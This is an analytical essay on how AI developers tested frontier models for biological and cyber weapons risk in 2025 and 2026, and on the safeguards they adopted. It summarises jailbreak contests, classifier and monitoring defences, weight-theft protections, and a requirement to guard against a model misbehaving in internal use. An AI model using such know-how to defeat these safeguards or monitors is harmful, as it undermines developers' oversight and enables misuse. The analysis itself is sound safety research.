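Part of the trouble was that models soon outscored experts on public question sets. Low scores would have been reassuring, but nobody knew what high scores implied for real attacks. In one part of LAB-Bench, for example, models must find errors that the test's makers inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test was more informative because it covers practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing.

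They also complained that outsiders could not check the more realistic tests. Deloitte's marking scheme is secret, and Anthropic did not explain where its limits of 2.8 and 5 came from. The upper limit is especially puzzling because the internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would score only four times as much. No model could reach a ratio of 5 unless scores can exceed 100%.

Anthropic gave an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. In a footnote, Epoch AI suggested this formula:

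raw uplift = (score with the model − score without it) ÷ score with the model

A ratio of 5 then gives exactly 0.8, so the two limits agree. But from a baseline of 25%, a perfect plan reaches only 0.75. Stein-Perlman called the limits for the planning trial and the weapons knowledge questions "absurd". If scores cannot exceed 100%, the trial could fail to clear a model but could never show that it was dangerous.

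The tests also left out physical obstacles. Some sceptics argue that laboratory work depends on manual skills that people learn only through practice, and that attackers would struggle to get equipment and a workspace without being noticed. Ho and Berg thought such objections might be overstated, since many people already have access to laboratories, but no developer had answered them with tests.

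Ho and Berg nevertheless considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and did not rule it out. Anthropic had also published more than its competitors, reporting ten biological evaluations, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It was the only developer they examined that stated clear risk limits for individual tests.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) is the company's best reply to the sceptics. It accepts that planning on paper is an imperfect stand-in for an attack, but argues that the trial shows AI could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, so the models appeared to have improved. Cheaper DNA synthesis and ready-made laboratory kits had also lowered some physical barriers.

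On manual skill, Anthropic cited a small laboratory trial it had run in 2024. Participants who used Claude did not do measurably better than those who had only the internet, but all eight participants did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that inexperience in the laboratory might hold beginners back less than many people thought, though the hint is weak because the procedures were basic. The company's case did not depend on proving the danger. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the possibility of AI helping individuals to make and use such weapons as "not yet empirically established".

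Two larger studies later tested the difference between performance on paper and in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

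The advantage was much smaller in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models for eight weeks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without, though those with models tended to get further through the steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

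The laboratory trial suggests that Anthropic's figure of 2.53 overstated the practical help a beginner would get from models of that generation. It does not show that the precaution was a mistake, because Anthropic had no such trial to go on in May 2025, and because so few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

### The cyber tests

Because the policy set no threshold for cyber, Anthropic used "ASL-3" in that part of the system card as an informal label for skills that could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite ones do much more. In one scenario it considered, it becomes somewhat easier to launch more attacks big enough to cause economic catastrophe, either because low-level groups get help against poorly protected targets or because elite hackers can run many operations at once. In the other, unsophisticated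 criminals carry out far more of the small attacks that already cost companies large sums. Anthropic saw the difficulty of automating attacks as the main barrier to both. It reserved "ASL-4" for models that could let a poorly resourced state operate like a top hacking power.

The tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, which covered attacks on websites, weaknesses in encryption, exploiting flaws in software on a remote server, reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code) and attacks across several connected machines. Anthropic estimated that a person would need under 90 minutes for an easy challenge, up to four hours for a medium one and much longer for a hard one. The model had a code editor, a command line and standard hacking tools. Anthropic saw no sign that refusals lowered its scores.

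| Challenges | Solved | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 12 of 15 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 |
| Exploitation | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Network | 2 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | – |
| Total | 31 of 58 | 23 of 29 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 14 |

Claude Opus 4 also solved 22 of 39 challenges from Cybench, a public collection, but the categories in the table already include these.

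Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 30 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 5% chance of success on each has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of solving the challenge. The model may therefore usually fail at a challenge counted as solved. Failure is more informative, since a model that fails all 30 times probably has less than a 10% chance of success per attempt.

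Allowing many attempts is fair in cyber tests, because a hacker can often see at once whether an attack worked and easily try again. For its bioengineering questions, however, Anthropic preferred the average score to the score of the best of 30 answers, because an attacker would not know which answer was right.

None of the cyber tests had a pass mark. Anthropic concluded that the models did not show "catastrophically risky capabilities" and that the improvement was in line with their general progress in coding. The scores on hard challenges support this conclusion. Real systems are also more complex than the exercises, change quickly and resist repeated break-in attempts.

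The verdict is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's concern about low-level groups attacking poorly protected targets. Claude Opus 4 solved 23 of the 29 easy challenges, which are probably the closest match for that scenario. Anthropic did not explain why it did not consider this result dangerous or what score would have changed its mind. It also did not run a cyber trial, like the one on weapons planning, to measure how much more a beginner could do with the model than without it.

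The most realistic tests were three cyber ranges of 25 to 50 machines each, which the model attacked using specialised software. Anthropic called these and the network challenges its key indicators of catastrophic risk. Yet it published no scores for the ranges, and said only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the ranges, and called Anthropic's reasoning "very unclear". Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four network challenges.

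The cyber tests also resembled real harm more closely than the biology tests did. A model that breaks into a simulated network is doing much of what it would do in a real attack, but a good laboratory plan still needs a person to carry it out. A high cyber score is therefore less ambiguous than a high biology score, which makes the lack of a cyber threshold a bigger gap, though Claude Opus 4 might not have reached a sensible one.

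### What ASL-3 switched on

The new protections against misuse centred on real-time classifiers. To build them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden uses, clearly acceptable uses and acceptable uses that were close to forbidden ones. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to tell them apart. At first the classifiers targeted only biological weapons, not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran its biology-related misuse prompts.

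Anthropic was mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably defeat the safeguards across a whole subject. It expected a beginner to need dozens of answers, so an occasional harmful answer mattered less than a method that kept working. Anthropic had held a public contest to test an earlier set of classifiers, which were built to block questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past them on the first question, only four got through all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. The classifiers Anthropic released were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests, so they may have been easier to defeat.

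Other measures dealt with jailbreaks that got through:

- Slower and more capable monitoring systems looked for them after the event.
- Contractors watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access.
- A bug bounty paid $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks on CBRN topics. Anthropic had announced a trial version in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.
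- Anthropic planned to retrain the classifiers on variations of each new jailbreak, often within days.

Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions from the classifiers. Staff checked each applicant's legitimacy, security and record of following the rules, and could switch the classifiers back on if they suspected misuse.

Claude Opus 4 had only ordinary protections against cyber misuse. Anthropic trained it to refuse requests for things like ransomware and monitored its services for people developing malicious software, but no dedicated cyber classifier backed up the model's refusals.

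The other half of ASL-3, the protection of the model's weights, did help against cyber risk, because it guards against theft whether the thief wants to make a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expired automatically. Company computers blocked unapproved software.

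Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weight files are very large, such limits give security staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, for example, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to transfer. These limits were still preliminary in May 2025.

The new security was meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that specifically targeted Anthropic or a handful of equally capable private groups. Anthropic left out these states and groups because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm they could do. That may have been a reasonable judgement for Claude Opus 4, but it left the weights exposed to some of the attackers best able to use a model's hacking skills. Securing the weights also could not stop a hacker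 from misusing the model through an ordinary account. Anthropic later extended its classifiers to cyber misuse, a change it describes as part of the launch of Claude Fable 5.

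## OpenAI in 2025 and the charge of unequal evidence

OpenAI's decisions allow a closer comparison of biology and cyber than Anthropic's, because OpenAI had a High threshold in both areas and the same advisory group judged models against both. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4's hacking skills without setting a threshold. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. It treated all four as High in biology but none as High in cyber.

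### Two definitions of High

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined the High level differently in the two fields.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Gives meaningful help | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks |
| Who uses it | A novice with a basic technical background | Anyone |
| What becomes possible | Creating a known threat | Automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
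| Harm OpenAI expects | More frequent attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups | Many more of the existing kinds of cyberattack, which could tip the balance against defenders |
| Safeguards needed | Against misuse and theft | Against misuse and theft, and against the model itself misbehaving in large-scale use inside OpenAI |

The biology definition covers help given to a person who still does the work, while the cyber definition mostly covers automation. Either kind of automation is enough to meet the cyber definition.

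Automating a task is a higher bar than helping someone do it, and OpenAI's own framework is evidence of this. A model can reach the Critical level in biology by making a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention, once somebody connects it to laboratory equipment, whereas doing the whole job alone in cyber only reaches High. If OpenAI had applied its biology wording to hacking, the test for High would have been whether a model meaningfully helps beginners with known kinds of attack, and a model would probably have reached that level much sooner.

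OpenAI could answer that it based its thresholds on the level of danger. In both fields, a High model is one that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A beginner who made a known pathogen might kill thousands of people, while one who wrote ordinary malware would usually do far less damage. If attackers need scale to cause severe harm with computers, it makes sense to base the cyber threshold on scale.

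This answer is weaker for skilled attackers, because a model could make them far more effective before it automates anything. The definition could cover this case, since it lists the two kinds of automation after the word "including". In its test reports, though, OpenAI considered only those two. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended exploring whether to consider other routes to cyber harm.

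In biology, OpenAI had by then taken precautions beyond those its written threshold required. Its definition of High capability covers only help to novices, but while it was planning the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, experts warned that a model might also help specialists create known biological threats. OpenAI guarded against that risk too before release.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had prepared for its biology decision. A month before releasing ChatGPT agent, it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It had already put early versions of the safeguards on models it considered below that threshold, including o3, released in April.

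The tests of ChatGPT agent gave mixed results. OpenAI ran the main ones on versions of the model that do not refuse dangerous requests.

| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | Average of 40% | Above the average, but no better than earlier models |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | Median expert 42% | OpenAI's best score so far, but below the median expert |
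| Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | Strong expert 63%, experts' consensus 80% | Between the two |
| Designing new biological threats, judged by specialists | None | No significant help beyond existing resources |

SecureBio found more cause for concern. Eight of its staff tested a version of the agent without safeguards. They thought it was about as good as o3 on tasks that gained little from searching and comparing many sources, but better on tasks that gained more. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on a thorough literature search, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. It was also more accurate than o3 at identifying the easiest ways to do the most harm. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the newer model, and the agent could not answer the 15 hard virology questions that o3 had also struggled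 with.

OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with the unprotected model. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It answered questions at close to a specialist's level but was less reliable at operating software. The experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. Beginners would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

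Neither these opinions nor OpenAI's own trial showed that the model had crossed a threshold about novices. In the trial, novices took written quizzes on two dangerous biological agents with and without ChatGPT agent. With it, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. The participants used the version with safeguards, so the trial measured how well the safeguards worked and could not show what the model would do without them.

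OpenAI decided on High because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and it believed that several improvements that each looked minor could together move a model past it. This reasoning guards against the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum described.

The cyber results were easier to interpret. ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI also tested it on two cyber ranges, one of them deliberately easy. The model completed neither range alone or with hints, and succeeded only when testers gave it part of the solution code. OpenAI concluded that the model's cyber skills were comparable to o3's and, like o3's, below High.

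Matching o3 shows only that the new model was no more dangerous than one OpenAI had already cleared. The cyber ranges are better evidence for the verdict, because a model that needs somebody to write part of an attack cannot automate the whole attack.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2-Codex

GPT-5, released in August, performed about as well as o3 in both biology and cyber. SecureBio found that it scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 42.0% for o3 and 22.6% for human experts, and that the two models were also close on most other biology tests. OpenAI found them comparable on capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. Yet it treated GPT-5 as High in biology and below High in cyber. OpenAI still had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and said its main reason for the High designation in biology was "organizational readiness"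 for later, more capable versions.

The two verdicts are consistent, because GPT-5 appears to have been much further from the cyber threshold. The main version completed none of five cyber ranges unaided. A smaller version completed one of the easier ranges in two of 30 attempts. Pattern Labs, a security company that tests AI models, found GPT-5 better than o3 at hacking but unable to solve any of the company's four hard challenges. It judged that GPT-5 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

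That distance shrank quickly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, released in November and December, were models for long programming jobs. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. The table also includes CVE-Bench, a public test in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. The 87% figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), and the range results for the last two models come from its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

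| Model | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | Cyber ranges completed | Verdict on cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | Not reported | 0 of 5 | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% | Below 87% | 9 of 11 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Above 76% | 87% | 8 of 11 | Below High |

For the later models, OpenAI counted a range as completed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, so these figures show what the models could sometimes do. OpenAI credited much of the improvement to compaction, a technique that lets a model keep working after it has filled its short-term memory.

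Outside testers saw a smaller change in November. Pattern Labs, by then called Irregular, found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better at hacking than GPT-5 and perhaps slightly worse. The new model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. Irregular concluded that its results did not suggest the model could do either of the things in OpenAI's definition. But Irregular had not had time to make full use of compaction, which OpenAI considered one of the main sources of the model's new ability.

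The Safety Advisory Group decided that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not meet the criteria for High. It also asked for harder tests and faster work on cyber safeguards. In the same system card, OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future".

On 10 December, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cyber. It also described High as including models that could "meaningfully assist" attackers, which is closer to the biology definition. Eight days later, it released GPT-5.2-Codex and judged the model by the older wording about automation. It again placed the model below High, but predicted that a model would soon reach that level.

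GPT-5.2-Codex did much better in Irregular's tests than its predecessor. It succeeded in 79% of attempts at simulated network attacks and 80% of attempts at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 37% and 41% in November, even though Irregular left out the easy challenges this time. Each success cost an average of $5.90 to $32.80 in computing fees, depending on the type of challenge. The model still solved nothing in a separate set of scenarios that required planning an attack in several stages. Unlike in November, OpenAI published no overall judgement from Irregular with these figures.

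OpenAI made its next announcement before releasing its next model. On 23 January 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would reach High in cyber "soon" and had been preparing, as VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement* (2026) reported.

### Three tests, all of them required

OpenAI explained its cyber verdicts with a rule that it stated in November and set out most fully in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High. It had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each demanded three skills. OpenAI matched each skill with a test:

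- professional-level capture-the-flag challenges for finding advanced ways to break into systems;
- cyber ranges for carrying out a whole operation towards a goal;
- CVE-Bench for consistency, which lets an attacker increase the damage or avoid discovery.

OpenAI would consider a model High only if it did very well on all three evaluations, but even that would not prove the model was High, because it could still fail against a well-defended company. OpenAI pointed out that capture-the-flag challenges follow prepared routes, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and its cyber ranges have no active defenders and fewer distractions than a real network.

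The rule for rating a model High is harder to meet than the definition of High. Under the definition, a model is High if it automates either whole operations or finding and exploiting flaws. But the rule would keep a model below High if it could not complete enough cyber ranges, even if it were excellent at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI justifies this by saying that severe incidents of both kinds needed all three skills. But people carried out those incidents, and a team can divide its work. If a model's users already have two of the skills, the model only has to supply the scarce third.

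Requiring every test also affects which mistakes a developer makes. Suppose, using invented rates, that each test wrongly fails a dangerous model 10% of the time and wrongly passes a harmless one 30% of the time, and that the errors are independent.

| Rule for treating a model as High | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models treated as High |
|---|---|---|
| It passes all three tests | 27% | 3% |
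| It passes at least two | 3% | 22% |
| It passes at least one | 0.1% | 66% |

Requiring all three avoids unnecessary safeguards but makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be missed. That is a sensible choice if safeguards are burdensome and a missed model does limited damage, but it is incautious.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.2-Codex depended on the model's consistency. It scored 87% on CVE-Bench, which was too low, while the next model passed with 90%, so the pass mark must lie between those figures unless OpenAI moved it. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, and the two scores differ by about three of those 102 attempts. If the attempts were independent, luck alone would typically move a score near 87% by about three percentage points, so the consistency test by itself could hardly distinguish the two models. OpenAI did have other grounds for treating the next model differently,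 because it was also clearly better on the cyber ranges.

OpenAI defended the demand for consistency by arguing that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with large-scale attacks. Repeated failures can alert a defender, but many attackers can tolerate them. A criminal who tries thousands of websites does not need to break into every one, and judging by Irregular's figures, each attempt costs little.

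OpenAI gave a model's mistakes less weight in biology than in cyber, though they should arguably count for more in biology because it is harder to try again. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent found errors that could set a user back by months, but OpenAI still treated the model as High capability in biology.

### What the charge amounts to

The charge of unequal evidence is that OpenAI required less evidence of danger to add safeguards for biology than for cyber. It added biological safeguards because it could not show that its models were below the threshold, but for cyber it waited for evidence that a model had the necessary abilities, even while predicting that one soon would have them.

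OpenAI's wording in December gives the charge some support. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex "does not reach" High in cyber. On the model's ability to speed up AI research, a third field with a High threshold, the same document said that the test results allowed OpenAI to "rule this out", which is a stronger statement than it made about cyber.

Critics made parts of this argument in 2025, but the full version is mainly an inference from OpenAI's documents. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the cyber definition vague and incomplete. Stein-Perlman complained more generally that developers' test reports mostly do not support their conclusions. The blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for asking what it could rule out, but was writing about Claude Opus 4, which had no cyber threshold to rule out.

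There is a good logical defence of OpenAI. If a High model must pass all three tests, then failing any one of them rules a model out, and OpenAI would have been using a rule-out standard in cyber all along. Its behaviour in February fits this reading. It called the pass marks "canary thresholds", meaning early warnings, and added safeguards as soon as a model passed them all, without claiming proof that the model was High.

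The wording from November and December fits less well. OpenAI stressed then that even very strong results could fall short of High, which suggests that a model might have passed every test and still gone without the safeguards. No model passed them all in 2025, so the company never had to show which policy it was following.

Even on the more generous reading, OpenAI treated disappointing results very differently in the two fields. ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert on laboratory protocols, and experts doubted that beginners could manage without practical skills, but OpenAI still decided that the model might be High in biology. In cyber, one score below the pass mark was enough to keep a model out of the High category. The charge is therefore stronger as a claim about how much confidence OpenAI placed in its tests than as a claim about the formal rule.

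### Whether larger losses explain the difference

One defence of unequal standards is that a biological attack could do more harm, so a developer should act on a weaker suspicion. The break-even rule supports this in principle. Suppose that safeguards cost the same and work equally well in both fields. A developer who protects a model in biology but not in cyber is consistent only if:

p(bio) × r × L(bio) > C > p(cyber) × r × L(cyber)

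It follows that the expected loss must be greater in biology, which means:

L(bio) ÷ L(cyber) > p(cyber) ÷ p(bio)

If OpenAI thought a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous in biology and a 30% chance of being dangerous in cyber, the expected loss would be greater in biology only if a biological disaster did more than three times as much harm as a cyber one. Many people would accept that a pandemic would be that much worse than a cyberattack. OpenAI could therefore have been right to protect only against the biological risk, even if it thought the model was more likely to be dangerous in cyber.

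The ratio alone is not enough, because C must also fall between the two expected losses. In the earlier invented example, the cyber loss was a tenth of the biological loss, and the break-even probabilities were 20% for cyber and 2% for biology. On those figures, leaving GPT-5.2-Codex without High safeguards made sense only if OpenAI thought the chance of danger was below 20%. OpenAI gave no estimate, but a company that expects its models to reach the High threshold soon, and plans as though the next one could, may well put the chance above 20%.

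The burden of safeguards could widen the gap between the break-even probabilities. High status in cyber also required protection against a misbehaving model in large-scale internal use, which High status in biology did not. OpenAI warned in November that defensive and offensive cyber work often look alike, which makes filters more burdensome or less effective. The extra requirement and the difficulty of filtering both raise the probability at which cyber safeguards become worthwhile.

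However, OpenAI did have some safeguards in place. It trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to refuse requests for malware, and the model refused every example in a small test set written by experts. OpenAI also monitored its services for abuse and was piloting trusted access for defenders by December. The relevant benefits and drawbacks are therefore those of adding the remaining safeguards, and both are probably smaller than those of going from no protection to full protection.

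However, this defence does not easily explain the verdicts. Under its framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold from evidence of what the model can do. It considers harm when it sets the threshold, and the quality of safeguards after a model has crossed it. The framework has no instruction for the advisory group to ask for more evidence in a field where safeguards are expensive or losses are smaller. If OpenAI did so, it may have acted sensibly, but it was following an unwritten rule.

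### Whether cyber tests give clearer answers

Another defence is that cyber tests leave less doubt than biology tests because they can reproduce most of an attack. OpenAI acknowledged in June that its biology assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

This difference can justify different decisions without different standards. A disappointing result should lower a developer's suspicion a great deal if the test is good and only a little if the test is poor. Let m be the chance that a dangerous model fails the test, and h the chance that a harmless model fails it. After a failure, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes:

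p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × h)

Suppose a developer starts with a 30% suspicion that its model is dangerous in each field, and a harmless model fails either test 90% of the time. If a dangerous model would fail the cyber test only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the suspicion to about 2%. If a dangerous model would fail the biology test half of the time, a failure lowers it only to about 19%. A developer with a break-even probability of 10% in both fields would then protect against the biological risk but not the cyber one, even though the model failed both tests and the developer applied the same rule.

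OpenAI could reduce some of the biological uncertainty itself. It was planning trials in which novices would attempt harmless laboratory tasks, the kind of study that Hong and colleagues later published. But such trials are slow and expensive, and OpenAI had to decide about ChatGPT agent before it had a result.

For GPT-5, the claim that cyber tests give clear answers is convincing. A model that cannot complete any of five simulated attacks, after 30 attempts at each, probably cannot automate attacks on well-defended targets. The tests of the later models gave much less clear answers, as OpenAI's own reports show in several places.

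The number of attempts affected the results. ChatGPT agent failed the easier of its two ranges in all 16 attempts in July, but succeeded once when OpenAI gave it 30 attempts for the GPT-5 report. If its chance of success on each attempt was one in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

The method of testing mattered too. Compaction greatly raised OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while Irregular, which could not make full use of it, found no improvement over GPT-5. Results also depended on the test, as GPT-5.2-Codex beat its predecessor on capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench but completed one fewer cyber range. In February, Irregular found that GPT-5.2-Thinking, which OpenAI had never treated as High in cyber, did better on simulated network attacks than the first model OpenAI had treated as High. The result may be due to the different software Irregular used to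 run the two models.

Because OpenAI regarded its test results as a lower bound, a score just under the pass mark is weak evidence that a model is safe. But the ranges were also easier than real attacks, since they had no defenders and their networks were tidy. The scores could therefore understate or overstate a model's real ability, and OpenAI did not estimate which error was larger. By December, cyber testing had a problem similar to the one in biology, because the models did well on most of the available tests and nobody could be sure what those scores meant outside them.

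### The reasons OpenAI gave at the time

OpenAI did give reasons for caution in biology. In June, it cited the stakes and the weakness of its assumptions, and wrote that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. These are versions of the arguments from larger losses and from untestable danger, but OpenAI applied them only to biology and did not compare it with cyber. It also put biological tests ahead of chemical ones partly because of severity, so it was willing to rank risks by potential harm. It did not publish a similar ranking of biology and cyber, and its definition of severe harm set the same minimum for both.

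OpenAI explained its cyber ratings by the models' abilities alone. It did not argue that the losses were smaller, that the safeguards cost more, or that its tests were reliable enough to rule out a High rating. It emphasised that the tests were not that reliable, and listed the limitations of each. Supporters can use the break-even rule to build a consistent case for OpenAI's decisions, but they have to supply most of the comparison themselves.

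OpenAI's reason for treating GPT-5 as High in biology is the hardest to reconcile with what it did later. The company did so mainly to prepare for more capable versions. In November and December, it expected a model to reach High in cyber soon, so the same reason applied, arguably more strongly, because cyber scores were rising quickly while GPT-5's biology scores were barely different from o3's.

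This may be because OpenAI already had working biological safeguards but was still building its cyber safeguards. By August, it had spent more than a year on the biological safeguards and was running them on ChatGPT agent, so extending them to GPT-5 took relatively little work. OpenAI later said the cyber safeguards had taken months of intensive work. A High model cannot go on sale without adequate safeguards, so a High verdict in December could have delayed GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI never gave this as a reason, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced the advisory group.

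If the safeguards were the real obstacle, the harm from waiting for them depended on how long the gap lasted. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber safeguards on 5 February 2026, seven weeks after GPT-5.2-Codex. A short gap limits how many attacks an under-protected model can assist, and OpenAI could still monitor or withdraw a model that ran on its own servers. In biology, however, OpenAI had been unwilling to accept even a short gap.

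## Google DeepMind, xAI and other developers

Not all developers treated the two risks as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had thresholds for both in 2025, and its first warning was about cyber risk. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was closer to Anthropic and OpenAI's approach, since it put dedicated filters on its model Grok 4 for biological and chemical weapons but not for hacking.

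### Google DeepMind's first warning

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one as an early warning. The gap should be wide enough that, if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model built before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, crossed the alert threshold for cyber but not for CBRN. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) puts the model below the critical level for cyber but warns that a revised version might reach it within months. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had launched the model without a safety report, so outsiders learned of the warning only after the release.

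The two critical levels differed in more than subject.

| | CBRN | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Someone with few resources | Anyone |
| What they attempt | An attack with mass casualties | A high-impact attack, for example on a well-defended organisation or critical infrastructure |
| How much the model helps | Substantially increases their ability | Cuts the cost or resources needed to a tenth or less |
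| Compared with | No generative AI | The AI and other tools of 2024 |

The cyber level was more exact, but it was hard to reach. A tenfold cut in an attack's cost means removing 90% of it. Google DeepMind later divided attacks into seven stages, from scouting the target to doing the damage. If every stage cost the same, a model that made six of them free would cut the total only sevenfold. Real costs are probably concentrated in a few stages, so a model that was good at those could have a much larger effect.

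The choice of comparison made the critical level even harder to reach in cyber. Help that 2024 models could already give did not count towards it, whereas all of a model's help counted in CBRN.

Google DeepMind had a second cyber level, for models that drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly protected organisations. It tested for this level with capture-the-flag challenges, reasoning that a model that did badly on them could not automate a whole attack. Poor results could not rule out the first cyber level, however, because a model might still help people with parts of an attack that the challenges did not cover. The company therefore added 50 challenges that tested scouting a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, which Google DeepMind set at the level of an experienced professional.

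### From one precaution to two

The CBRN warning came on 1 August 2025, with the release of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches at some stages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that CBRN weapons are difficult to make and that attempts often fail, but the company could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level.

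Google DeepMind responded much as Anthropic had in May. It took measures to stop the model giving dangerous answers, and set up automated monitoring with human review of flagged conversations. It also wrote a safety case, a structured argument that the protections were good enough, and an internal council reviewed it before launch. Its security already met the standard its framework required for the CBRN level.

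Deep Think was also still above the alert threshold for cyber risk. The company reported only that it had "deployed mitigations" for this risk and was continuing to test more often.

| Model | Cyber | CBRN | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Alert | No alert | More frequent cyber tests and faster work on cyber safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert | Alert, critical level not ruled out | Unspecified cyber safeguards, and CBRN safeguards backed by a safety case |
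| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alert | No alert | Precautionary safeguards for both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Alert | No alert | Continued safeguards for both |

Google DeepMind's fuller response to CBRN in August follows from its findings, since it had ruled out the critical level in cyber but not in CBRN. However, the evidence for the two findings may not have been equally strong. In each field, the model managed some steps and failed at others. Its CBRN answers did not reliably get through every difficult stage, and outside testers found mistakes that only an expert would notice, yet the company remained unsure whether the model had reached the critical level. In cyber, the model again solved only 4 of the 12 hard skill challenges, and the company concluded that it was below the critical level.

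This is partly because a tenfold cut in costs is easier to rule out than a "substantial increase" in ability. But the model attempted the cyber challenges by itself, while the critical level concerned how much it could help people. A model that cannot finish a hard challenge alone may still save a skilled attacker a lot of work.

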